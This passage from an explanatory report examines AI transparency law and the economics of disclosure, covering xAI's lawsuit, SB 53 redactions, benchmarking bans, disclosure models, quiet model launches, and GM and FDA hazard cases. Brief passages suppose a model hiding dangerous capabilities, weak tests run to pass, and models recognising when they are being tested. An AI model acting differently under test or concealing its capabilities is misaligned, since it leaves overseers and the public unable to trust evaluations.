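xAI's main trade secret argument was that California was taking its property without paying for it. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids this, and trade secrets can count as property. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't identified its own specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". A company in this position has to describe its secret in order to protect it, but courts can accept sensitive documents under seal, so this isn't an impossible demand.

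xAI also argued that the law violated its right to free speech by forcing it to publish information. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political speech. California would still have to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and demands no more than necessary. Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point once both sides had produced more evidence.

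xAI's third argument was that the law was too vague to follow. Bernal wasn't persuaded, partly because the law has a precise list of topics and xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI found no published decision as of November 28. Bernal has paused the original case, and developers still have to publish their summaries. In the appeal, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company still hasn't named a specific secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

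Her question matters for other laws too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could nullify them. Hattingh thinks SB 53 is safer than AB 2013, because it deals with mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and lets developers redact trade secrets. Redactions address the property claim well but the free speech claim less well, since a developer would still have to publish the rest.

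### Who checks a redaction

Under SB 53, developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The redaction clause in AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 doesn't name anyone who has to check that a redaction was necessary. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should still exist if an investigator demands it, but the investigator would need some reason to be suspicious. Hattingh compared four state bills in September 2025, two weeks before SB 53 became law, and found that the New York, Illinois and Michigan bills let the attorney general ask for the unredacted text, while California's did not.

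Suppose Corvid, the imaginary developer from earlier, reports that it tested its latest model on the control software of water plants, but redacts the method and the result as trade secrets. Corvid may be protecting a valuable invention, or it may be hiding that the model broke into every plant. Ines can't tell which from the public version, and the redaction clause doesn't require any official to find out.

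The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar complaint about the whole law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The rules are also unclear for developers who want to follow them. Martinez notes that a developer may hold other companies' secrets under confidentiality agreements, and that it's uncertain which justifications for redacting them would be good enough.

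Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk, although they could still redact the same information on other grounds, such as public safety. The proposal would also require developers to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the company a hearing. US rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

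These changes seem sensible, but the attorney general would need people who can judge whether a testing method is valuable to rivals. Developers could also respond by writing vaguer reports, which would leave them with less to redact.

The EU relies more on confidential disclosure to officials. Article 78 of its AI Act requires the authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers give the European AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their models, but can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. The AI Office can therefore notice if a summary leaves out something important, but the public depends on it to check and to object to any omissions it finds.

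### Contracts that restrict testing

Trade secret law lets people test a public product, but a customer can give up that freedom by contract. Of the six API providers whose terms could restrict benchmarking, Cohere is the most explicit. Abraham and Bucknall quote its ban on using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products. A university group that compares models' hacking skills probably isn't competing with Google, but its lawyers might not want to rely on that.

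Switching to another seller doesn't always avoid these restrictions, since the host Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its own terms. Cohere did well on the rest of Abraham and Bucknall's Scorecard, so a provider can publish a lot about its models while forbidding its customers to check what it publishes.

Providers sometimes enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. But that was a dispute between rivals, and Abraham and Bucknall give no example of a provider punishing an academic. Facchini's bias audit, which covered models from several of these companies, was published, so the clauses haven't stopped all independent testing. It's much harder to know how many audits they have prevented, because a researcher who drops an audit after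 talking to a lawyer has no results to publish.

A provider might also struggle to win in court. X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeals judge questioned the company's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. But a provider can close an account without going to court, and losing access to one of the best models could itself be a serious penalty for someone who studies them.

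Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to be open about their methods, have no commercial motive, and notify the provider within a fixed period. They model the rule on existing protections for whistleblowers and in areas such as copyright.

Such a rule would be most useful if it also covered account closures. But someone testing for dangerous capabilities has to ask for dangerous things, such as working malware, and can look exactly like a criminal. A criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Registering researchers before they start would help, but it would exclude people like Deepa Gupta, who come across a problem by accident. Requiring a non-commercial motive might exclude evaluators that charge for their work.

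A safe harbour also wouldn't help outsiders test models they can't reach. It could have protected Ines when she tested Corvid's API, but she couldn't test the model while only Corvid's own engineers were using it.

### The case for secrecy, and telling a regulator

Developers have secrets worth protecting. A company that spends heavily to learn which training data works best has less reason to do so if rivals can get the answer for free. Theft is also a danger. On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of trade secret theft and economic espionage (Notter, 2026, *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide*).

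Trade secret law is harder to use when employees move to a rival. xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that former xAI employees had brought with them. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case for good because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A company that can't count on winning in court after a leak has reason to tell fewer people its secrets.

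This is a strong argument for keeping weights, code and training methods secret, but a much weaker one for keeping safety test results secret. A rival that learns that Corvid's model can break into water plants knows that such a model is possible, but still has to work out how to build one.

Some information, such as a new testing method or the details of a training dataset, is both valuable to rivals and important for safety. One compromise is to show it to a regulator who must keep it confidential. Hattingh accepts that this could plausibly satisfy some of the public interest in training data. California already does this with summaries of the risks from internal models, which only officials with a specific need to know may read.

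A government that breaks a promise of confidentiality may have to compensate the company. When a company claims that a disclosure law takes its property, much depends on whether it had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency pesticide data after the government assured it that the data would stay secret. The Supreme Court ruled that publishing this data would be a taking, but that Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, under a law that no longer promised secrecy.

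In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The court decided that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy, even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

Hattingh worries that broad redaction rights could create the same expectation for AI. If a state lets developers keep safety information secret for ten years and then finds that the public needs it, the developers may be able to block publication or demand compensation. The state can reduce this risk by setting out the exceptions before it collects any information. California's Public Resources Code, for instance, exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy. Under a similar rule for AI, developers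 would know, when they submitted their test results, that the state might publish evidence of a serious danger.

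## What firms gain and lose by disclosing

A developer has good reason to publish safety test results when its model does well, since customers will usually pay more for a product they trust, and to keep quiet when the model does badly. But customers can work this out, and may become suspicious of a developer that publishes nothing. In theory, that suspicion could make firms disclose almost everything, even without a law requiring it.

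### Why silence should give a firm away

Economists call this prediction unraveling. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) credits it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981.

Suppose many firms each sell a product, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free. It can stay silent but can't lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

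If every firm stays silent, buyers expect average quality and pay 0.5. A firm with quality 0.9 can get 0.9 by proving its quality, so it discloses, and so does every other firm above 0.5. Buyers now know that the silent firms are all between 0 and 0.5, so they pay only 0.25 for a silent firm's product. Every firm above 0.25 then wants to disclose, which lowers the price of a silent firm's product to 0.125, and so on.

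Suppose that every firm with quality below *t* stays silent, and buyers pay *t*/2 for a silent firm's product. A firm just below *t* could get almost *t* by disclosing, so it won't stay silent unless *t* is 0. Every firm therefore discloses, except perhaps one with the worst possible product, which gets nothing either way.

If the AI market worked this way, a missing system card would be as informative as a terrible one, and disclosure laws would add little.

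However, the argument generously assumes that buyers know the firm has a test result, care about it, and think about why they haven't seen it. It also assumes that the firm can prove what it says. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the firm could publish its test results and have a reputable independent body vouch for them. But without a chain of custody, even an honest developer with excellent results can't fully prove that those results apply to the model on sale.

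Quiet deployment undermines an even earlier step in the argument. A customer who doesn't know about an update doesn't expect a safety report on it, so they can't hold the lack of one against the developer.

### When disclosure costs something

Unraveling also assumes that disclosure is free. If it isn't, some firms will stay silent. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) traces this result to a 1982 paper by Boyan Jovanovic.

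Suppose disclosure costs *c*. A firm with quality *q* gets *q* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't. The firm exactly at the threshold *t* is indifferent, so:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

Firms below 2*c* therefore stay silent. If disclosure costs 0.1, the worst fifth of firms say nothing and buyers pay 0.1 for their products. If it costs 0.5 or more, no firm gains by disclosing.

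Buyers here value the products of non-disclosing firms correctly on average, at 0.1, but they can't tell a firm at 0.01 from one at 0.19. This matters little to someone choosing a mediocre product, but a lot to someone looking for the one model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because that model's developer is among the firms that have stopped disclosing.

Disclosure takes staff time and could help an AI developer's rivals. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could also expose companies to lawsuits. Unlike *c* in the example, this risk is probably much higher for a developer with bad results, so the firms whose results outsiders most need have even more reason to stay silent.

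### When some firms have no result

A firm may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose, which makes it easier for other firms to hide unfavorable results.

Suppose buyers think that half of all firms have never tested their product. These firms have an average quality of 0.5. Of the other half, those below *t* hide their results, and their average quality is *t*/2. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average quality of all the silent firms:

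price of a silent product = (½ × ½ + ½*t* × ½*t*) / (½ + ½*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*)

An informed firm discloses only if its quality is above this price. Setting the price equal to *t* gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An informed firm with quality below 0.41 stays silent and sells its product for 0.41, however bad the product is.

If the share of untested firms is *u* instead of a half, the same calculation gives *t* = √*u* / (1 + √*u*).

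| Share of firms with no result | Informed firms stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.49 |

The top row is the surprising one. If only one firm in a hundred has no result, about nine others can hide behind it.

This kind of hiding is easy in dangerous-capability testing, because outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran or how hard it tried to get the model to do something dangerous. The US agency NTIA has complained about the same problem, saying that readers can't tell whether a developer is being vague or doesn't know.

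### When buyers don't get suspicious

Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a secret number and could either show it to a guesser or say nothing. The guesser then had to guess the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, while guessers earned more when it was right.

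In theory, the guessers should have assumed the worst when a sender hid the number. But many guessed too high, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Senders expected this, showed the good numbers and hid the worse ones.

In the original example, disclosure is free and every firm knows its quality. If a share *n* of buyers now pay 0.5 for any silent product, the average price of a silent product is *n*/2 + (1 − *n*)*t*/2, and firms with quality below *t* = *n*/(1 + *n*) stay silent. Even if only one buyer in five does this, the worst sixth of firms can stay silent.

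People who buy access to AI models rarely get feedback that would make them more suspicious. A company that wrongly assumes its supplier's model is useless for making weapons may never discover the mistake, because its staff only use the model to summarise invoices.

Daughety and Reinganum reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a firm can disclose its safety at a cost or let buyers infer it from the price. A few naively optimistic buyers raise profits for both safe and unsafe firms and weaken the incentive to disclose, while naively pessimistic buyers strengthen it. A safe firm that faces little liability can signal its safety by charging more than it otherwise would, but this seems unlikely to help much with AI, because a high API price could just mean that the model is expensive to run.

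### Firms that would rather not know

The best argument against a simple law that forces firms to disclose comes from Polinsky and Shavell (2010). Firms have to spend money to learn about their products' risks, and they may spend less if they have to publish whatever they find.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and is worth 10 to buyers if it is safe and 4 if it is risky. The firm doesn't know which without a test. If nobody knows, the product sells for the average, 7.

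Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests gets 10 half the time and 4 half the time. The average is 7, which it could get without testing, so a firm that has to pay for a test will skip it.

Now suppose silence is legal, and a silent product sells for *s*. A firm that tests gets 10 if the product is safe. If the product is risky, the firm says nothing and gets *s*. Its expected price is (10 + *s*)/2, compared with *s* if it hadn't tested, so the test earns:

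(10 + *s*)/2 − *s* = (10 − *s*)/2

The value of *s* depends on how many firms test. Suppose 500 of 1,000 firms test, and half of those tests find a safe product. Then 250 firms announce that their products are safe, 250 know that theirs are risky and keep quiet, and 500 have nothing to report. The 750 silent products are worth 6 on average, so a test earns a firm (10 − 6)/2 = 2 on average. Firms whose tests cost less than 2 will keep testing. Under the duty, they all stop, so nobody learns which of the 1,000 products are safe.

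The full model is less extreme, because firms still gain something from testing when they must disclose the results. A firm that knows how risky its product is can set a better price for it. But firms always gain more from testing when they can keep quiet about bad news, so more of them test. Which rule is better for society depends on whether the good news from the extra testing is worth more than the bad news that firms hide. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better, but they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which.

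This argument is a problem for anyone who wants AI developers to publish everything, but it doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. In the model, allowing silence benefits the public only through favourable results, because those are the only ones firms reveal voluntarily. People looking for dangerous capabilities mostly want the unfavourable results, and in the example, allowing silence gets them 250 reassuring announcements and no warnings.

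However, the model leaves out a big advantage of private testing, which is that firms can fix the problems they find. When Polinsky and Shavell add a firm's safety efforts to the model, they assume for simplicity that the firm chooses them before it learns the risk. AI developers can learn the risk first, as several did in 2025 when their test results led them to add safeguards against help with biological weapons. If those 250 firms quietly fix their products, the public benefits from the tests without seeing the results.

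The risk that a disclosure law will discourage testing also varies by capability. A developer needs to know how well its model writes code to sell it, and will learn something about the model's hacking ability in the process. Customers don't ask how well a model explains virus production, so the results of testing that can only hurt the developer. If a disclosure law discouraged any testing, it would probably be this kind.

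### Requiring the test as well

Polinsky and Shavell's remedy is to regulate testing as well as disclosure. They write that if the government could perfectly control how much firms learn about their products, it should make firms disclose everything they learn. A firm that has to run the test can't protect itself by staying ignorant.

It is hard to write down the right test. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers have to expose a mattress to a flame and check how it burns for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A firm can pass tests like these and still know very little about how its product will fail.

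AI makes this worse because test results depend so heavily on the tester's effort. Suppose a law required Corvid, the imaginary developer with the dangerous model, to test whether the model could attack water plants. Corvid could leave the safety filters on, give the model three attempts, and truthfully report that it failed every time. A useful requirement would have to cover the filters, the number of attempts, and the tools available to the model, and somebody would have to update it whenever the models improved.

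A duty to disclose only works if someone can find out whether a firm has a result. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. These powers give the government an advantage over private auditors, who can usually see only what a company has agreed to show them of its internal models.

A developer could also report bad results to a regulator but not to the public. In the example, a confidential report doesn't change *s*, so the firm keeps its reason to test. This reason weakens if the regulator responds to bad results with an order that costs the firm *F*. The test then earns (10 − *s* − *F*)/2. With *s* at 6, the firm still tests as long as it expects the order to cost less than 4. Confidential reporting therefore avoids much of the problem that Polinsky and Shavell describe, but only if the regulator's orders aren't so costly that firms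 would rather not test.

Evidence from other industries on the effects of disclosing bad news is mixed. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of harm or malfunction. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) examines the effect on new devices. Innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, according to the summary Cunningham presented in July 2026.

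This finding gives only limited support for keeping quiet, because innovation fell mainly as a result of firms learning about problems with their competitors' products. Losing the ability to hide their own problems mattered less. Some of the devices that firms didn't develop might have repeated a rival's mistake. The study also didn't measure safety testing, so it can't show whether firms started looking less carefully for faults.

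Disclosure duties can also help outsiders catch false claims. Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, studied 53 countries that had introduced mandatory reporting on companies' environmental, social and governance records. Afterwards, external monitors detected significantly more misleading statements on these subjects, mainly in larger companies and in areas with stronger scrutiny. A simpler explanation is that monitors now had something specific to check, though companies may have started misleading people more often. A published safety score would likewise give independent AI testers a specific claim to check, provided they can get access to the model.

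### What liability changes

For the results so far, Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms don't have to pay for the harm their products cause. They also consider two kinds of liability.

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, every firm takes exactly the required care, so none pays. Customers suffer any remaining harm themselves and so still care about risk. The results are therefore the same as before, and either disclosure rule could be better.

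Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be fully compensated, so they don't care how risky the product is, and it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its future legal bills to set its prices.

That result is good for customers but odd for outside oversight. The firm takes proper care and charges a price that reflects the risk, yet it has no particular reason to tell anyone what it found. Polinsky and Shavell add one exception, which is that the firm may want to warn customers even about bad results if they can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. The same logic could apply to Corvid, which would have a strong reason to warn water plants first if it had to pay for every attack on them that its model made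 possible.

In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte (2017) model a firm that faces liability and also needs a regulator's approval. They find that the firm may test too little if it expects to pay for only part of the damage, and that it may test too much even when it is fully liable. With AI, too little testing is the more plausible worry, since a catastrophe could easily cost more than a small developer is worth.

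Liability can also reduce what the public learns about a product's risks. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee considers harm that nobody could have known about until some customers had suffered it. Under strict liability, a seller may test its product secretly and too much, so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices. It may also test too little because it fears that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result.

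The problem continues after a product goes on sale. Ben-Shahar, in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that more severe liability after a recall makes manufacturers more likely to leave a product on the market too long. He also argues that the law weakens their incentive to learn about the risks of products already in use. An AI developer can withdraw a model much more easily than a carmaker can recall cars. But withdrawing a model for safety reasons still draws attention to the fault, whereas a silent update might fix it without leaving an obvious record for a lawyer to find.

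Victims also have to know whom to sue, and quiet deployment hinders this more directly than it hinders disclosure. A hospital might trace an attack to a coding assistant but not know who developed the codenamed model it runs on. Even if the developer comes forward, the hospital may not be able to show which version was running at the time of the attack.

### Two launches in spring 2025

Two releases a few weeks apart show how a large developer can launch a model without its safety documents.

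Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and presented it as its most intelligent model. It didn't publish a model card, its name for a system card, until April 16, about three weeks after the public could start using the model. Before then, Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available.

OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the codename Quasar Alpha, so outsiders used it without knowing who had made it. When OpenAI released the model under its own name on April 14, it did not publish a system card, which would have reported on the model's safety. It told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

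Both explanations are reasonable up to a point. Developers can add what they learn from an early release to the final document, and OpenAI already had more capable models. If an older, stronger model has passed a set of tests, a weaker one is less likely to pose unexpected risks. But it could still have weaker safeguards, and only a test of that model would show this.

In the theory's terms, both companies gave customers an innocent reason for their own silence. A reader in early April couldn't tell whether Google had finished its tests or whether it disliked the results. Labels such as "experimental" and "not frontier", which developers choose themselves, make silence look normal, as the untested firms did in the earlier example.

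The labels give little indication of how long people will depend on a model. OpenAI was still selling its April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 in the autumn of 2026, when Facchini repeated his bias audit on it.

### Good news and bad news in the Transparency Index

Two launches are too few to show how common this is, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies. It also separates disclosures that help sell a model from those that might put people off, so it is a useful test of the theory.

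| What companies disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of capabilities, published with the release | 12 |
| Tests of risks, published with the release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Which outside parties they contracted to assess risks | 5 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

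Nearly every company publishes scores that make its model look impressive, but far fewer publish scores that might make it look dangerous. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests with the release. Google, which the Index scored on Gemini 2.5, did not. This pattern is close to what Polinsky and Shavell would predict for firms that can choose what to reveal.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

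The Index also shows the limits of judging each company by a single model. It scored OpenAI on o3, the company's flagship at the time, so the missing GPT-4.1 card did not affect the score. A company can document its best-known model carefully and release others with much less documentation.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of the others stricter. Individual companies give clearer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

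The earlier rise came in 2024, when the team asked companies to fill in reports instead of searching for public information itself. Companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average, before the EU's AI Act placed any duties on them. Some companies seem willing to disclose quite a lot if someone asks them precise questions and publishes the answers side by side.

This worked less well the second time, when only seven companies submitted reports, down from fourteen in 2024. The team wrote reports for six companies that hadn't submitted one in 2025, but ten more that it had contacted got no score, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Zhipu, which later gave away Ox Alpha under a codename, didn't respond. Companies with no score don't appear in the ranking, whereas the unraveling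 argument assumes that buyers would treat them as if they had scored close to zero.

### Whether customers punish silence

Some customers seem to reward disclosure. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to other businesses. Together with Amazon (39), they averaged 68, more than double the average of the companies that sell to both businesses and consumers.

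Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers are more demanding because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only four such developers, and Amazon was unremarkable. Smaller developers may also find openness easier if their models are less capable, since they have fewer alarming results to publish. The Index offers some support for this in the case of computing power, where developers disclosed the least if their models were thought to have used the most.

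Business customers also mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know whether a supplier trained its model on pirated books or will leak the bank's customer data. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger attack a power station.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry safety group) that the Index scored, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. If so, the fear of bad publicity pushes companies to disclose a minimum but doesn't start the race that the theory of unraveling predicts, in which each firm discloses more to distinguish itself from the ones just below it.

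The response to Ox Alpha suggests that many users don't penalize firms at all for withholding information. They used it heavily for a week without a system card or even the name of its maker. It was free, which presumably made them more forgiving, and programmers could judge for themselves whether its code worked. Few seemed to mind that they had no comparable way to judge whether it was dangerous.

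### People who bear the harm but don't buy the product

The theory has a deeper problem with dangerous capabilities, because in every example so far, the people harmed by an unsafe product are its buyers. That is why they pay 10 for a safe product and only 4 for a risky one.

Suppose instead that all the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. The product is worth 10 to its buyers whether or not it is safe, so *s*, its price when the firm stays silent, is also 10. The gain from testing, (10 − *s*)/2, is therefore zero. The firm has no commercial reason to disclose, and none to test even though the law lets it hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for allowing silence is much weaker here because it depends on customers paying less when a firm is silent.

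A dangerous capability may even raise a model's price. Security companies will pay for a model that is very good at finding software flaws because they want to find the flaws before criminals do. A developer might therefore advertise its model's hacking ability but say little about how easily someone could bypass its safeguards. The Index found a similar split, with 12 companies publishing capability tests and three publishing safeguard tests.

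Third parties can still sue after they are harmed, if they can identify the developer and it has enough money to pay. They can also press for a law or embarrass the company. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki embarrassed OpenAI, which responded the next day, although they weren't threatening to take their business elsewhere.

All of these take time, and publicity depends on someone noticing the problem. A water company that has never bought anything from Corvid can't pay Corvid less for keeping quiet, and it may not know that it has a reason to ask.

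## How long hazards stay hidden

A water company that has never heard of Corvid's model may eventually learn about it from a researcher's warning, a news story or an attack. How long that takes depends mostly on how many people use the model, how often they run into the dangerous behaviour, and whether they tell someone who can act on it.

### Waiting for the first report

Before release, a developer relies on tests. Suppose a fault appears in a share *r* of all uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean set of tests leaves plausible:

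(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, if Corvid runs 1,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail in up to 0.3% of uses. At ten million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, Corvid would need three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

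After release, users test the model by using it. Suppose *N* people use it every day. Each has a chance *r* of encountering a particular fault that day, and anyone who encounters it reports it with probability *p*. On average, there are *N* × *r* × *p* reports a day, so the first report takes about 1/(*N* × *r* × *p*) days to arrive.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Wide launch | Small, quiet launch |
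|---|---|---|
| Daily users (*N*) | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Chance of meeting the fault each day (*r*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of reporting it (*p*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Average wait for the first report | 1 day | 1,000 days |

These waits are averages. About one time in 20, the actual wait is at least three times as long, or more than eight years for the small launch.

In both launches, an average of about 100 people encounter the fault before anyone reports it, because one person in 100 reports it. In the small launch, those 100 encounters are spread over nearly three years.

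A small launch does expose fewer people to the fault once the report arrives. If Corvid takes a week to respond, another 700 people will meet the fault in the wide launch, but probably nobody will in the small one. The small launch also gives Corvid nearly three years to find the fault itself, which matters a lot if a single encounter could cause a disaster. But this only helps if Corvid keeps looking. If it takes three years without a report as proof of safety, and then launches the model widely, ten million people will get a model that still has the fault.

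The table uses the same *p* for both launches, which favors the quiet one. People who don't know who made a model, or that anyone is testing it, may not know where to complain. If this cuts *p* to 1 in 1,000, the first report takes 10,000 days to arrive, and about 1,000 people encounter the fault by then. A small launch can avoid this problem if the developer announces it publicly.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to discover this way than ordinary faults. Most users never ask a model to attack a water plant, so *r* is very small. The people who do ask may want to attack one, and a criminal who gets a working attack has good reason not to report it.

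A report also helps outsiders only if it reaches them. If they can see a share *q* of the reports, their average wait is 1/(*N* × *r* × *p* × *q*). When every complaint goes to a company's private inbox, *q* is zero, and the public learns nothing from them, however many users the company has. Even a public complaint can go unread, as Deepa Gupta's post about Bing's chatbot did for most of three months.

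### The GM ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had a deadly fault in its cars for more than a decade. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, described what happened in his 2014 report to GM's board.

In 2002 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine would then stop, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash.

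GM engineers knew by 2004 that cars were stalling, and some newspaper reviewers wrote about it in 2005. But GM treated the stalls as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem, and the engineers dealing with them didn't make the connection to the airbags. In 2007, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, considered investigating why airbags in these cars weren't inflating, but decided against it.

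In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, the hardware equivalent of a silent update. As a result, GM's own investigators couldn't work out why the problem seemed to affect only older cars.

An outsider solved the puzzle after Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010 and her parents sued. An engineer working for their lawyer took the car's switch apart, compared it with a newer one, and found that the two had the same part number but different parts inside.

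GM started recalling cars in February 2014, nearly 12 years after DeGiorgio approved the switch. By the end of March, the recall covered about 2.6 million vehicles. The company first linked 13 deaths to the fault, but its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124.

This hazard is hard to put into a single category because the stalling was public almost from the start, while for years nobody at GM seems to have fully understood the danger. But in a 2015 settlement with US prosecutors, GM admitted that some of its staff had understood the link to the airbags since about the spring of 2012. The company kept the deadly defect from its regulator and customers for about 20 months, until it told NHTSA in February 2014.

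About one person died for every 21,000 recalled cars, so a single family or garage could hardly have noticed a pattern. Somebody had to collect the cases, and GM was in the best position to do it.

### Device injuries that only the regulator could see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected cases of harm from medical devices but kept a large number of them out of public view. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, makers of some devices could send the agency periodic summaries of known problems instead of filing a separate report on each one in MAUDE, the public database that doctors and researchers search. The programme was meant to save time on familiar problems so that new ones would stand out.

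The programme dated from the 1990s, but few people outside the agency and the industry knew how big it was until March 2019. That month, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public files since 2016.

One example is the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue during operations. According to Jewett, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports, so *q* in the formula was below 1%.

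This misled people who were looking for the problem. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping with an operation when a stapler locked up. He searched the public database for similar cases and found little. When he surveyed other surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

The FDA knew about this hazard, but the public didn't. In the same month as Jewett's article, the agency warned doctors that it had received more than 41,000 reports about staplers between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old files, which Kao and Cunningham later used to study innovation.

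The case shows why confidential reports to a regulator may not be able to replace public ones. The reports reached an agency with the power to act, but not the surgeons choosing a stapler, who most needed the information. California's confidential summaries of the risks from internal models could leave the same gap if an official learns that a model is dangerous but the people who could defend against it don't.

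### Medicines withdrawn for causing harm

Drug companies test medicines on people before selling them, but a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. Some hazards therefore appear only after a drug goes on sale.

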